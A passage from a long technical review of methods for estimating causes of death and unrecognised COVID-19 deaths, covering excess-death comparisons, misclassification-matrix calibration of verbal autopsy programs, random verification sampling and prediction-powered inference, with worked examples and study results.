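Estimates of excess deaths don't use cause of death, so they don't depend on testing or on the cause listed on a death certificate. They include deaths that the pandemic caused indirectly, such as overdoses or heart attacks among people who avoided hospitals. They also fall when the pandemic prevents deaths, for example from influenza.

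Kiang and colleagues compare their total of 995,787 with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimate of slightly less than 1 million excess deaths. Daniel Weinberger, a Yale epidemiologist who worked on another analysis of excess deaths, told Scientific American that the undercount was in line with other such analyses and that the new method was more sophisticated and more granular. *Direct and indirect mortality impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) estimates 1,065,200 excess deaths from March 2020 to 1 January 2022, with an interval from 909,800 to 1,218,000.

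The estimates agree less closely when the comparison is limited to deaths from the infection itself, which the model is supposed to count. Lee and colleagues attribute 84% of the excess to infection (interval 65% to 94%), or about 895,000 deaths, with an upper limit of about 1,001,000. The estimate by Kiang and colleagues is just below that limit. The highest ratio in their sensitivity analyses, 1.44, would mean 1.21 million COVID-19 deaths. That is close to the upper limit for excess deaths of every kind, so the ratio is probably too high.

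Excess deaths can be lower than COVID-19 deaths, although Kiang and Stokes described excess deaths in 2024 as an upper bound. In California's hospitals, Chen and colleagues counted 44,301 reported COVID-19 deaths but estimated 36,407 excess deaths from natural causes.

A comparison by state is a stricter check than a national one. The table shows how far Lee and colleagues' estimates of excess deaths exceed reported COVID-19 deaths, next to Kiang and colleagues' estimates of unrecognized deaths.

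| | Excess deaths minus reported COVID-19 deaths | Unrecognized COVID-19 deaths from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 10,500 | 11,501 |
| South Carolina | 5,900 | 7,224 |
| Texas | 22,000 | 24,024 |
| Florida | 19,500 | 7,718 |
| California | 38,600 | 11,613 |
| New York | 6,700 | 23,005 |
| United States | 216,300 | 155,536 |

The two methods agree well in Alabama, South Carolina and Texas, where the model found large undercounts. In Florida and California the model found far fewer deaths. Some of that gap is expected, because the excess includes overdoses and injuries, which Lee and colleagues estimated at about 103,000 nationally. But Chen and colleagues found about 15,500 excess deaths from natural causes in California that no certificate linked to COVID-19. Their count covered only 12 months and excluded nursing homes and hospices, while the model found 11,613 deaths in 22 months.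 Either some of the excess had causes other than COVID-19 or the model missed some cases.

New York is the opposite case. The model's 23,005 unrecognized deaths and the reported deaths add up to about 85,000, which is above Lee and colleagues' upper limit of 81,500 for all excess deaths in the state. Paglino, Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *Excess natural-cause mortality in US counties*, also found little sign of undercounting in that region. In metropolitan counties of the Middle Atlantic states, reported COVID-19 deaths exceeded excess deaths from natural causes.

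Both results could be right if distancing and masks prevented many deaths from other respiratory diseases, an explanation given in Boston University's *New Analysis Reveals Many Excess Deaths Attributed to Natural Causes*. Or the model may overstate COVID-19 deaths in New York because the disease caused so many of the hospital deaths there in spring 2020. Either way, the national totals agree partly because differences between states cancel out.

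This weakens a conclusion by one of the researchers, Elizabeth Wrigley-Field. She argues that because the model's total is so close to the CDC's, the immense harm of 2020 and 2021 came from the virus and not from the measures against it. Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the country as a whole but find that indirect effects outweighed direct ones among people under 44.

The check is also less independent than it looks if the final model kept the predictors of the 2024 design, which included excess deaths in each county and month. Estimates of excess deaths are uncertain too. Paglino and colleagues estimate that 162,886 excess deaths from natural causes were not recorded as COVID-19 between March 2020 and August 2022, but their interval runs from 14,276 to 308,480, which is wide enough to contain almost any plausible total from the model.

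### Following infections instead of certificates

Data from Slovakia allow a comparison based on each person's own test results. Barančok, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of COVID-19 in Excess Mortality in Slovakia*, linked nearly all of the country's deaths from 2020 to 2022 to health insurance bills. They counted a death as associated with COVID-19 if it occurred within a set number of days after a health care contact billed for a confirmed infection.

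They chose the limit by extending the period one week at a time and counting the deaths each week added. Soon after an infection, each week adds many deaths, but fewer than the week before. The weekly number later levels off, which suggests that the remaining deaths are unrelated to the infection. The resulting limit was 70 days for the early waves, 98 for Delta and 63 for Omicron.

The method found 35,399 associated deaths, against 21,395 that officials had attributed to COVID-19 and 31,789 excess deaths. In 18,017 cases the person had a confirmed infection but another official cause of death. The method's total is about 3,600 above the excess, which is much closer than the official count. Barančok and colleagues did not check whether the infection contributed to each death, and in a year with many mild infections some people will die of something else within 63 days of a positive test.

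The method also misses people who were never tested. It found no confirmed infection for 4,013 people whose official cause of death was COVID-19, two-thirds of whom had bills showing only a suspected case. A person who died at home without seeing a doctor would not appear at all, yet Kiang and colleagues set out to find these deaths.

Testing the dead can fill part of that gap. In the Brazilian state of Ceará, teams investigated 2,115 deaths outside hospital and confirmed 280 as COVID-19, according to *Validation of verbal autopsy and nasopharyngeal swab collection*. They swabbed only suspected cases, so the result depends on whom they suspected. A mortuary in Lusaka, Zambia, tested more widely, covering 9,145 of the 12,919 bodies brought there between April 2020 and August 2021, according to *COVID-19 mortality sentinel surveillance at a tertiary referral hospital in Lusaka, Zambia*. About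 four-fifths of the people with both a test and a verbal autopsy had died at home. Results like these could show directly whether a model trained on hospital deaths works for deaths at home. But the mortuary tested very few bodies in some months because the country was short of kits.

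## Third approach: correct the model's counts with its measured error rates

In the third approach, a health service runs an existing program, unchanged, on all its interviews and counts the deaths assigned to each cause. It then corrects the totals with error rates measured on a small set of verified deaths. Researchers call this "calibration", although it is unrelated to whether a model's probabilities are right. The correction changes the cause fractions but not the cause assigned to each death.

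*Regularized Bayesian transfer learning for population-level etiological distributions* (Datta, Fiksel and colleagues, 2018) makes the strongest case for the approach. A verbal autopsy has 200 to 350 questions, while a country may have only 20 to 100 verified deaths of its own. That is far too few to learn how every symptom relates to every cause, but it can be enough to learn how often a program mistakes one broad cause for another. The program can come from anywhere and does not need retraining. Since health ministries mostly need totals, a program that is often wrong about individual deaths can still be useful if its errors follow a stable pattern.

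### Why counting flagged deaths gives the wrong total

Missed cases and false alarms rarely cancel out, so the share of deaths that a model flags usually differs from the true share. Take a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.85, the values that Kiang and colleagues measured on hospital deaths. The false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity, or 0.15. If a disease causes 10% of deaths, the model flags

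0.79 × 10% + 0.15 × 90% = 21.4%

of all deaths, more than twice the true share.

| True share of deaths | Share the model flags |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 42% | 42% |
| 80% | 66% |

The model's count is right only when the disease's true share is 42%. It also understates changes in that share. If a health programme halved the disease's share from 10% to 5%, the flagged share would fall by only about a seventh.

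Rearranging the equation gives the true share:

cause fraction = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.214 − 0.15) / (0.79 − 0.15), or 10%. The correction can also reverse the order of causes. *Correcting for Verbal Autopsy Misclassification Bias in Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates* (Fiksel, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a program recognises 95% of deaths from cause A and 65% of deaths from cause B. The program assigns 53% of deaths to A and 47% to B, but the true shares are 30% and 70%.

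### When the correction becomes unstable

The formula divides by the gap between the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. With a gap of 0.64, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the corrected share by about 1.6 points. Suppose a program flags 30% of true cases and 20% of other deaths, a gap of only 0.10. If the true share is 10%, it should flag 21% of deaths. If it flags 22%, the corrected share is 20%, and if it flags 19%, the corrected share is minus 10%. If the two rates were equal, the program would flag the same share of deaths however common the disease was, and no formula could recover the true share from it.

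The error rates are estimates too. If the specificity of 0.85 comes from 200 verified deaths from other causes, its margin of error is about five points either way, so the corrected share could be anywhere from 2% to 17%. The raw share from 10,000 interviews has a margin of less than one point, but it is biased. Collecting more interviews would do little to narrow the corrected range, which depends mainly on the number of verified deaths.

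### Many causes and the error matrix

Real programs choose among several causes of death, so each cause has its own set of error rates. In the invented example below, 1,000 newborns each died of one of three causes.

| True cause | Deaths | Assigned to infection | Assigned to birth complications | Assigned to prematurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 500 | 250 (50%) | 100 (20%) | 150 (30%) |
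| Birth complications | 250 | 25 (10%) | 175 (70%) | 50 (20%) |
| Prematurity | 250 | 25 (10%) | 25 (10%) | 200 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 400 |

The percentages form the error matrix. Prematurity looks like the leading cause, with 40% of deaths, although infection caused half of them. Each column total gives one equation, such as

share assigned to prematurity = 0.30 × infection + 0.20 × birth complications + 0.80 × prematurity

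Gilbert, Fiksel and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Cause Calibration of Verbal Autopsy–Based Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates*, derive the general form:

q_j = sum over all causes i of (p_i × M_ij)

Here q_j is the share of deaths that the program assigns to cause j, p_i is the true share due to cause i, and M_ij is the share of deaths from cause i that the program assigns to j. The interviews give q and the verified deaths give M, so p is the only unknown. In the example, solving the three equations gives true shares of 50%, 25% and 25%. King and Lu's method uses an equation of the same form, but with patterns of symptoms in place of the program's answers.

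The matrix grows quickly with the number of causes. Five causes need 20 separate error rates, while 30 causes would need a table of 900 cells, which Fiksel and colleagues consider impossible to fill from a few hundred verified deaths. They therefore combined the causes into five groups for newborns and seven for older children. The corrected counts use these broad groups, so a ministry learns how many newborns died of infection but not how many died of tetanus.

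Even with few causes, solving the equations directly can give shares below 0% or above 100%. Datta and colleagues instead estimate the error matrix and the cause fractions together in a Bayesian model, which keeps every share within bounds and includes the uncertainty about the error rates in the result. The prior favors low error rates for the program unless the verified deaths provide evidence of higher ones. With no verified deaths, the model returns the raw count. The prior makes the estimates more stable, but it leaves some of the original bias in place when verified deaths are scarce.

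The program's answers also have to follow a different pattern for each cause of death. If it gave its answers in the same proportions for deaths from infection and deaths from birth complications, the equations could give only the total for the two causes.

### What has to stay the same

The correction assumes that a program misclassifies deaths from a given cause at the same rates whether or not anyone verified them. In *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift*, Fiksel, Datta and colleagues (2020) derive this from the assumption that each cause produces the same pattern of symptoms in verified and unverified deaths. The mix of causes can differ between the two groups. For example, staff can verify a disproportionate number of malaria deaths without biasing the estimate, because the analyst calculates error rates separately for each true cause.

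Zhu and Li instead make a missing-at-random assumption, under which verification may depend on recorded symptoms, but not on the cause once the symptoms are known.

Suppose malaria caused 200 of 1,000 deaths, and fever was present in 80% of the malaria deaths and 20% of the others. A program that flags every death with a fever as malaria would give a raw count of 320 malaria deaths, or 32% of all deaths, when the true share is 20%.

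In one district, families hide malaria deaths for reasons unrelated to fever, and staff verify 40% of malaria deaths and 80% of other deaths. In another district, staff ignore the cause of death but verify 80% of deaths with a fever and 20% of deaths without one.

| What decides verification | Measured sensitivity | Measured false-alarm rate | Estimate from correcting the count | Estimate from weighting by fever |
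|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 80% | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Fever only | 94% | 50% | −41% | 20% |

Each method gives the right answer in one district and a wrong one in the other. In the second district, an analyst could correct the error rates by weighting the verified deaths by fever before measuring the rates. That correction relies on the missing-at-random assumption, so it loses the main advantage of the third approach.

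Selection within a cause may be hard to notice. If families refuse tissue sampling mainly when the signs are clear, as some in Malawi may have done, the verified malaria deaths will mostly be those with unclear signs. The measured sensitivity will then be too low, and the correction will add too many malaria deaths.

Error rates can also change with age or over time. Fever became rarer among Brazil's COVID-19 deaths during 2021, so a program that relied on fever to identify these deaths would have missed a growing share of them. Datta and colleagues suggest letting the error rates vary with characteristics such as age, but warn that there are too few verified deaths to include more than a handful of characteristics.

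### Tests with known answers

Datta and colleagues tested the correction on child deaths with known causes, 948 from India and 728 from Tanzania. They trained InSilicoVA and Tariff, the method behind SmartVA, on deaths from other countries and used 50 to 400 local deaths to measure the errors. They then compared the raw and corrected shares of four groups of causes with the true shares. In Tanzania, the correction made both programs' shares much more accurate, but in India it made little difference.

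These tests drew the verified deaths at random from each country, so the assumption about equal error rates held by design. They show that a small number of verified deaths can be enough when staff choose them at random. Hospital samples are harder to use because they aren't drawn this way.

In simulations, the correction helped greatly when a program had one or two large, systematic errors. The corrected estimate was slightly worse than the raw count when a program made many small errors and the few verified deaths had a very different mix of causes from the population.

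### Error rates that differ by country

Early applications measured error rates using deaths from all the CHAMPS countries combined, because no single country had enough deaths. Pramanik, Zeger and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices*, showed that combining the countries hid real differences between them. But they had only 570 newborn deaths from six countries to estimate a five-by-five matrix for each country. That is an average of fewer than four deaths per cell, and about a third of the cells were empty.

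They reduced the number of unknowns by splitting a program's behaviour into two parts. "Intrinsic accuracy" is the chance that the program recognises a cause from its symptoms. When it fails, it falls back on its usual preferences, and the "pull" of a cause is the chance that it chooses that cause regardless of the truth:

sensitivity for a cause = accuracy + (1 − accuracy) × pull of that cause

share misread as another cause = (1 − accuracy) × pull of the other cause

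Suppose a program recognises 40% of infection deaths and distributes the rest according to its pull, which is 20% towards infection and 50% towards prematurity. It will assign 52% of infection deaths to infection (the 40% it recognises plus 12% from pull) and 30% to prematurity. With five causes, this model needs nine numbers instead of 20. It fits InSilicoVA's errors on newborns well. Those errors show a strong pull towards prematurity whatever the true cause.

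The model starts from this structure and departs from it where the data are strong enough. Each country's error rates likewise start from the average of all countries and move away from it only as far as the country's own verified deaths support.

In March 2026, the group applied the model to a larger set of CHAMPS deaths from seven countries. *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares the causes assigned by three programs with those that expert panels determined using tissue samples, for 1,379 newborns and 1,080 children aged one month to just under five years. The programs were InSilicoVA, InterVA and EAVA. EAVA applies physicians' rules and chooses among the matching causes by a fixed ranking.

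The programs recognised 62% to 85% of newborn deaths due to prematurity, but only 12% to 22% of those due to sepsis, meningitis and related infections (called sepsis from here on). They assigned 31% to 44% of the sepsis deaths to prematurity.

The new model's error rates were closer to the observed ones than a single set for all countries. The average gap shrank by 34% to 38% for newborns, depending on the program, and by 13% to 24% for older children. Some of this improvement is expected, because the comparison used the deaths the model was trained on, and a more flexible model will always fit those better. The 2023 study offers better evidence, because its country-specific model also beat the single set by 11% to 15% on measures that penalise needless complexity.

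When the 2023 study left out one country at a time and predicted its error rates from the others, the two models gave similar central estimates. The main advantage of the country-specific model was its more realistic uncertainty ranges. A country with no tissue sampling of its own therefore gets roughly the average error rates, with a wider range.

### Why programs miss sepsis

EAVA's sensitivity for newborn sepsis ranged from 6% in South Africa to 31% in Kenya, partly because it ranks sepsis near the bottom of its list of causes. In a group of 61 sepsis deaths, 37 met EAVA's criteria for sepsis, but it assigned only two of them to that cause. The other 35 also met the criteria for a higher-ranked cause, usually prematurity or pneumonia.

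An error like this comes from a fixed rule, so it should recur among unverified deaths, although its size would still depend on how often sepsis occurs with those other conditions. Errors due to poor interviews are less stable. To recognise a death from birth complications, EAVA requires the number of minutes before the baby first cried. Among deaths from birth complications that EAVA had assigned to prematurity, this number was missing in 11 of 17 cases in South Africa and 7 of 20 in Kenya. Better interviewer training could change such an error rate within months, and the rate may already differ between a research network and a national service in the same country.

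### What the correction did in Mozambique

Mozambique's national surveillance system, COMSA, records deaths in 700 areas of about 300 households each and interviews the families. Pramanik and colleagues corrected its figures for 1,192 newborns who died between 2018 and 2023, using the Mozambican error rates of all three programs together.

| Cause of newborn death | Raw share | Corrected share | 95% interval |
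|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 26% | 58% | 47–68% |
| Birth complications | 25% | 13% | 6–22% |
| Prematurity | 29% | 12% | 6–18% |

Before the correction, three causes appeared about equally important. Afterwards, sepsis accounted for more than half the deaths. The error matrix explains most of the change. In Mozambique, InterVA assigns an estimated 34% of sepsis deaths to prematurity and 37% to birth complications. If sepsis causes 58% of newborn deaths, each of these errors affects about a fifth of all newborn deaths.

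The correction also made the estimates much less precise. The corrected interval for sepsis spans 21 points, whereas chance variation among 1,192 deaths would give the raw 26% an interval only about 5 points wide. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, because the narrow one is calculated as if every answer from the programs were correct.

For 2,812 older children, the correction generally raised malaria's share and lowered those of pneumonia and diarrhoea. Most of the corrected intervals still included the raw figures, so the evidence for a change is weaker than for newborns.

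Earlier analyses shifted the estimates in the same direction. Fiksel and colleagues used deaths up to 2021 and a single error matrix for all countries. Their correction raised the estimated share of newborn deaths due to infection, which they defined to include pneumonia, from 49% to 62%, and lowered the share due to prematurity from 23% to 8%. Among older children, it raised the share of deaths due to malaria from 14% to 27%.

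These results conflict with older national estimates. Gilbert and colleagues attribute 10% of newborn deaths to prematurity, compared with 35% in a 2007 survey and 48% in a later estimate, neither of which corrected for misreading. They note that the periods and methods also differ, and advise seeking confirmation, for example from health facilities' records, before anyone moves resources.

Some of the disagreement could be about definitions. If a premature baby dies of an infection, a program that answers "prematurity" is partly right. In 26 of 340 newborn deaths, the CHAMPS panels named infection as the underlying cause and prematurity as the immediate one. Gilbert and colleagues therefore gave half the credit to each cause when a panel named two, and counted a program's second choice as well as its first. The newborn estimates barely changed, so this ambiguity probably doesn't explain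 the shift.

Both 2023 studies also report that the corrected figures fit the combined data better than the raw ones. This is evidence that the raw counts are incompatible with the errors seen in CHAMPS, but it cannot show that the same errors occur in COMSA. The COMSA deaths have no verified causes, and most of them happened outside hospitals.

That gap is the approach's weakest point. The CHAMPS deaths in the 2023 studies all came from hospitals, so King and Lu's caveat about hospital symptoms applies here too. When a child dies of an infection caught in hospital, the family may also describe the illness that brought the child in instead of the infection. For this reason both studies left out the newborns from South Africa, 274 of the 614 available. The exclusion amounts to a judgment that error rates from one kind of hospital would not carry over to deaths in Mozambican villages.

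The usual defence is that a disease produces much the same symptoms everywhere. *VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument but also publishes separate error rates for each country. It attributes the differences mainly to how diseases behave locally and how staff conduct interviews. Both could also differ between a hospital and a village in the same country, so the defence is only partly convincing.

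### Use in global estimates

*VA-Calibration* describes free software that corrects counts with the stored error rates, so a health service doesn't need access to the confidential CHAMPS records. By default, the software doesn't correct deaths assigned to "other". It also doesn't correct deaths assigned to any cause whose error rates vary by less than ten percentage points between true causes, because correcting them would make the equations unstable.

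The paper demonstrates the software on studies from the group that estimates children's causes of death for the United Nations. In one set of 190 newborn deaths from Ethiopia, the correction reduced the deaths attributed to birth complications from 31 to 12 and raised those attributed to pneumonia from 34 to 53. Half of the 190 deaths were assigned to "other", so the correction could not change them. In two other studies, from India and Nepal, physicians read the interviews. No error matrix exists for physicians, so Pramanik and colleagues used EAVA's, arguing that physicians reason in a similar way. But EAVA misses sepsis partly because of its fixed ranking, which physicians need not follow, so its error rates may correct for mistakes the physicians didn't make.

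These errors matter because most countries with high child mortality depend on verbal autopsy. *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (Sharrow, Hug and colleagues, 2026) attributes 36% of the world's 2.3 million newborn deaths in 2024 to prematurity, using estimates from the same group, which includes Datta and Pramanik. If programs elsewhere mistake sepsis for prematurity as often as they appear to in Mozambique, any uncorrected counts behind that figure would overstate prematurity and understate infection.

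## Fourth approach: choose the records to verify at random

The first three approaches start from deaths that staff have already verified and assume something about how staff chose them. In the fourth, investigators choose which deaths to verify at random, so the choice cannot depend on a family's shame, a doctor's hunch or the cause of death. The verification ratio is therefore 1, and the missing-at-random assumption holds by construction.

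The investigators also know each death's chance of verification, because they set it. Corbin and colleagues could restore every score in their simulations because they, too, had set the chances. A service that starts with hospital deaths that were already verified has to estimate them. A lottery requires no model of how families and doctors behave, and no evidence that deaths at home resemble deaths in hospital. But staff have to verify nearly every death the lottery picks, including the ones at home.

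### Simple, stratified and two-phase samples

In a simple random sample, every death has the same chance of being verified. If staff draw 100 deaths out of 1,000, each verified death represents ten.

Some records can have a higher chance of being chosen than others. In a stratified sample, investigators divide the deaths into groups, for example by age, and choose a sampling rate for each group. A service that wants to learn more about newborns can verify half of the newborn deaths and a tenth of the others, then give them weights of 2 and 10 when it adds up the total.

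A two-phase sample starts with cheap information about everyone and uses it to set the rates at which records are chosen for expensive verification. This suits verbal autopsy well, because the interview and the program's answer can serve as the first phase, and physician review or tissue sampling as the second.

Neyman allocation divides a fixed number of checks between groups in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no answer, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of cases in the group. It is largest when half the group are cases and close to zero when nearly all or nearly none are, so most checks go to large groups in which the answer is uncertain.

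In the example, a program flags 300 of 1,000 deaths as malaria, and malaria caused 80% of the flagged deaths and 10% of the others. The standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.3, so the flagged deaths should get 120 checks for every 210 given to the unflagged deaths. The table compares three ways to spend 370 checks. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

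| Design | Flagged deaths verified | Unflagged deaths verified | Standard error of malaria's cause fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 111 | about 259 | 1.9 points |
| All flagged deaths and a sample of the rest | 300 | 70 | 2.4 points |
| Neyman allocation | 135 | 235 | 1.4 points |

Verifying every flagged death is the least precise of the three for this purpose, because it leaves only 70 checks for the larger group. With this method, though, staff confirm or reject every case the program reports and learn exactly how often its flags are right.

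### Checking every flagged record and some of the rest

When researchers test a program that searches hospital records for patients with a certain disease, a clinician often reads patients' whole charts to establish who has it. If the disease is rare, the program flags few patients, and reading all their charts is feasible. Reading everyone else's charts is not feasible, so researchers often read a few convenient ones or none. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) proposes reading all the flagged charts and a random sample of the others.

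Their estimate of the cases that the program missed is

missed cases = cases found in the sample × unflagged records / sampled records

In the malaria example this is 7 × 700 / 70, or 70 missed deaths. The sensitivity is again 77%, as with Begg and Greenes' correction, but the lottery turns that correction's assumption into a fact. It also yields a formula for the error due to chance:

standard error of missed cases = N × √((1 − m/N) × p × (1 − p) / (m − 1))

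Here N is the number of unflagged records, m is the number sampled, and p is the share of cases in the sample. The term 1 − m/N falls to zero when staff verify all the unflagged records. In the example, the standard error is 700 × √(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 69), or 24 deaths. Each extra missed death lowers the sensitivity by about a quarter of a percentage point, so the standard error of the sensitivity is 6 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 64% to 87%.

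That is a wide interval for 370 verified deaths. To halve the standard error, staff would have to verify about 210 unflagged deaths instead of 70. The specificity, 91%, has a standard error of only 0.3 points, because nearly all of the 70 unflagged deaths will be due to other causes whichever ones the lottery picks.

A random sample can contain no missed cases even when some exist. If malaria had caused none of the 70 sampled deaths, it could still have caused up to 34 of the 700, according to the exact formula that Tang and colleagues give for this situation. The sensitivity would then be between 88% and 100%.

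Tang and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups of 3,000 patients, of whom 5% to 20% had the disease. Reviewers read 150 to 400 unflagged charts. When the analysis treated the reviewed charts as if they were the whole group, sensitivity was on average 13 percentage points too high and specificity 38 points too low. With the correct weights, the average error was half a point for sensitivity and almost zero for specificity, and the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The intervals for sensitivity were still 23 points wide on average.

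They then used real records from Duke University's health system. The program, called RECUR, looks for signs that breast cancer has returned, such as codes for chemotherapy, imaging or hospice care. Four reviewers read the charts of all 3,336 patients, so Tang and colleagues knew the right answers and could draw 500 samples to see how far off each estimate would have been. They included only patients whose records covered the whole period or showed a recurrence within it.

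| Recurrence within | Patients | Recurrences | Flagged charts (all read) | Unflagged charts sampled | True sensitivity | Typical error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2,503 | 108 | 136 | 125 | 63% | 14 points |
| 4 years | 2,051 | 136 | 168 | 150 | 65% | 11 points |
| 5 years | 1,649 | 156 | 190 | 175 | 68% | 8 points |

For recurrence within three years, the reviewers would have read 261 charts instead of 2,503, or 90% fewer. But the program had missed only 40 recurrences among the 2,367 unflagged patients, so a random sample of 125 of them would contain about two, each representing about 19 missed recurrences. If the sample contained one, two or three, the estimated sensitivity would be 78%, 64% or 54%. The method has almost no bias, but reviewers would have to read many more charts to tell whether the program finds half of the recurrences or three-quarters.

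Tang and colleagues also tried to distribute the checks more efficiently. They use the program's risk scores to divide the unflagged patients into five groups, and reviewers first read 75 randomly chosen unflagged charts. If these charts suggest that the missed cases are concentrated in some groups, Neyman allocation determines how many of the remaining checks each group gets. In simulations, this reduced the error by about 4% when the scores were informative. In the Duke records it brought no consistent gain, probably because 75 charts contain only one to three missed recurrences, too few to show where they are concentrated. Even an allocation based on every patient's true recurrence status would have helped only modestly, so Tang and colleagues treat this step as optional.

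They also tested a selection that was not quite random, in which the odds that reviewers checked a chart in the later round were 1.2 times as high if the patient had the disease. The estimates of sensitivity became too low, and fewer intervals contained the true value. In the malaria example, a verification ratio of 1.2 among unflagged deaths would raise the estimate of missed deaths from 70 to about 82 and lower the estimated sensitivity from 77% to 74%. Such an error is hard to notice next to a standard error of 6 points, and a larger sample would not remove it.

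### Adding a program's predictions to a small sample

Verifying deaths is expensive, while a program's answers cost almost nothing. Prediction-powered inference uses both. For a cause fraction, the formula is

estimate = average prediction for all deaths + average of (truth − prediction) for the verified deaths

Suppose staff verify a simple random sample of 100 of the 1,000 deaths, and by chance 36 of them are flagged, although the program flagged only 30% of all deaths. Malaria caused 29 of the 36 flagged deaths and 6 of the 64 others, so the verified deaths alone would put malaria's share at 35%. In the sample, the program made 7 false alarms and missed 6 malaria deaths, so it overestimated malaria's share by 1 point. Subtracting that point from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 29%. The true share is 31%. The corrected estimate is closer because it uses the predictions for all 1,000 deaths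 to account for the excess of flagged deaths in the sample.

Over many samples of 100 deaths, the standard error would average 3.4 points with the predictions and 4.4 without them. Staff would have to verify about 150 deaths to reach 3.4 points without the predictions.

The name comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which compared the method with two simpler ones. Using the predictions without correction produced intervals that missed the true value in every application. Using only the verified records gave valid but less precise intervals. For averages, the idea is older than the name. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) points out that survey statisticians know the formula as the difference estimator.

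A poor program does not bias the result, because the method measures the program's errors on the verified deaths. It can still make the estimate less precise than one based on the verified deaths alone. A later version therefore multiplies the predictions by a number between 0 and 1, which the analyst chooses to give the smallest error. With 0, the method ignores the program, and with 1, it is the same as the formula above.

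With this adjustment, the reduction in records to verify depends on how much of the variation in the true answers the program explains. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a program explaining half of the variation roughly halves the number of records to verify. The malaria program explains 48%. The rule becomes unreliable with fewer than 20 verified records, and Song and colleagues cite a proof that with so few, predictions help only if they are quite accurate.

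The correction works for any program, but it can give a wrong estimate when some deaths are more likely to be verified than others. In the earlier district, malaria caused 20% of deaths, the program flagged every death with a fever, and staff verified 80% of deaths with a fever and 20% of those without. The program's raw count is 32%. The 392 verified deaths include 128 false alarms and 8 missed cases, an average error of −31 points, so the corrected estimate would be about 1%. Weighting each verified death by the inverse of its chance of selection changes the average error to −12 points and gives the right answer, 20%. Investigators know these chances if they set them, but otherwise have to guess them.

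Song and colleagues used data on house prices to test a case where no weighting can help, in which the price itself affected whether it was recorded. Every method gave biased estimates, including the one that ignored the predictions. They also warn against "double-dipping", which means correcting a program with the records that trained it. The program looks more accurate on those records than it is, so the intervals become too narrow. An analyst can avoid this by training on part of the records, predicting the rest, and rotating the parts.

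### Causes of death from families' own words

Fan, Visokay and colleagues (2024), in *From Narratives to Numbers*, applied the method to verbal autopsies. They used only the families' free descriptions, not the long list of yes-or-no questions, which can take about an hour and distress the people answering. The deaths came from the reference collection behind SmartVA, so every one had a verified cause. Fan and colleagues grouped the causes into five broad classes, such as communicable disease and injuries.

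They trained several simple programs on five of the collection's sites and used them to classify deaths at the sixth, Uttar Pradesh in India. GPT-4 classified the same deaths without any training on the collection. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 60% to 68% for three methods that count words. It also refused to classify 1,503 of 6,763 narratives from all the sites. Fan and colleagues read these and found nothing useful about the cause of death. The most common one, which appeared 178 times, recorded only that the interviewee had thanked the interviewer.

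Fan and colleagues estimated how the cause of death varied with age. They kept the true causes for 20% of the deaths at the site and replaced the rest with predictions. Without correction, two of the word-counting methods gave estimates far from the truth. After correction, the estimates matched the truth for every program, whether it was accurate or not.

Fan and colleagues conclude that a cheap program can be as useful as an expensive one for making population estimates. They spent $3,000 running GPT-4 and almost nothing on the simple methods. That difference matters less now that language models are much cheaper. Verified deaths are still scarce, and Fan and colleagues do not say which deaths a researcher with a small budget should verify. They did not face this question in their own test because they knew every cause of death and chose which ones to hide. In a village, the verified 20%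 would have to include people who died at home.

### Testing the dead in Lusaka

A team in Zambia showed that selecting deaths to test almost at random can work for deaths at home. About 80% of Lusaka's dead pass through the morgue of the University Teaching Hospital, whether they died there or elsewhere. *Covid-19 deaths in Africa* (2021), by Lawrence Mwananyanda and colleagues, reports on 372 dead people enrolled there between June and September 2020. The team took a nasal swab from each and obtained a result for 364. The virus was present in 58 of them (16%) at the recommended threshold and in 70 (19%) if any trace counted.

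Of these 70 people, 51 had died outside hospital, and nobody had tested them while they were alive. Doctors had tested only 6 of the 19 who died in hospital. A count based on tests of living people would have included only 6 of the 70.

The team sampled deaths systematically rather than at random. According to Johns Hopkins' *COVID-19 deaths detected in a systematic post-mortem surveillance study in Africa*, a review of the preprint, the team took every fifth death in July and every third in August, with a limit of five a day that it dropped in September. Systematic sampling works as well as random selection if the order in which bodies arrive is unrelated to the cause of death. Johns Hopkins notes that the overall figure is weighted towards September, when the team enrolled most people. An analyst could correct for the changing rates by counting each sampled July death five times and each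 August death three times, but the daily limit further lowered the chance of selection on busy days, which may have been the worst days of the epidemic. i-Base's *High rates of undocumented COVID-19 mortality in Zambia without testing* adds that the team worked only on weekdays during office hours. The sample covered about 10% of the 3,676 deaths registered in the period.

The second round had a cleaner design. Gill, Mwananyanda and colleagues (2022), in *What is the prevalence of COVID-19 detection by PCR among deceased individuals*, describe 1,118 deceased people enrolled between January and June 2021, or 18% of the city's registered deaths. The team chose whom to enrol without access to clinical records. It aimed to include every infant and everyone who died in a health facility, but only one in three of everyone else. Each person from the one-in-three group therefore counted three times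 as much as the rest. This weighting raised the share with the virus from 29% to 32%, and the share of infected people who had died outside a facility from 57% to 79%.

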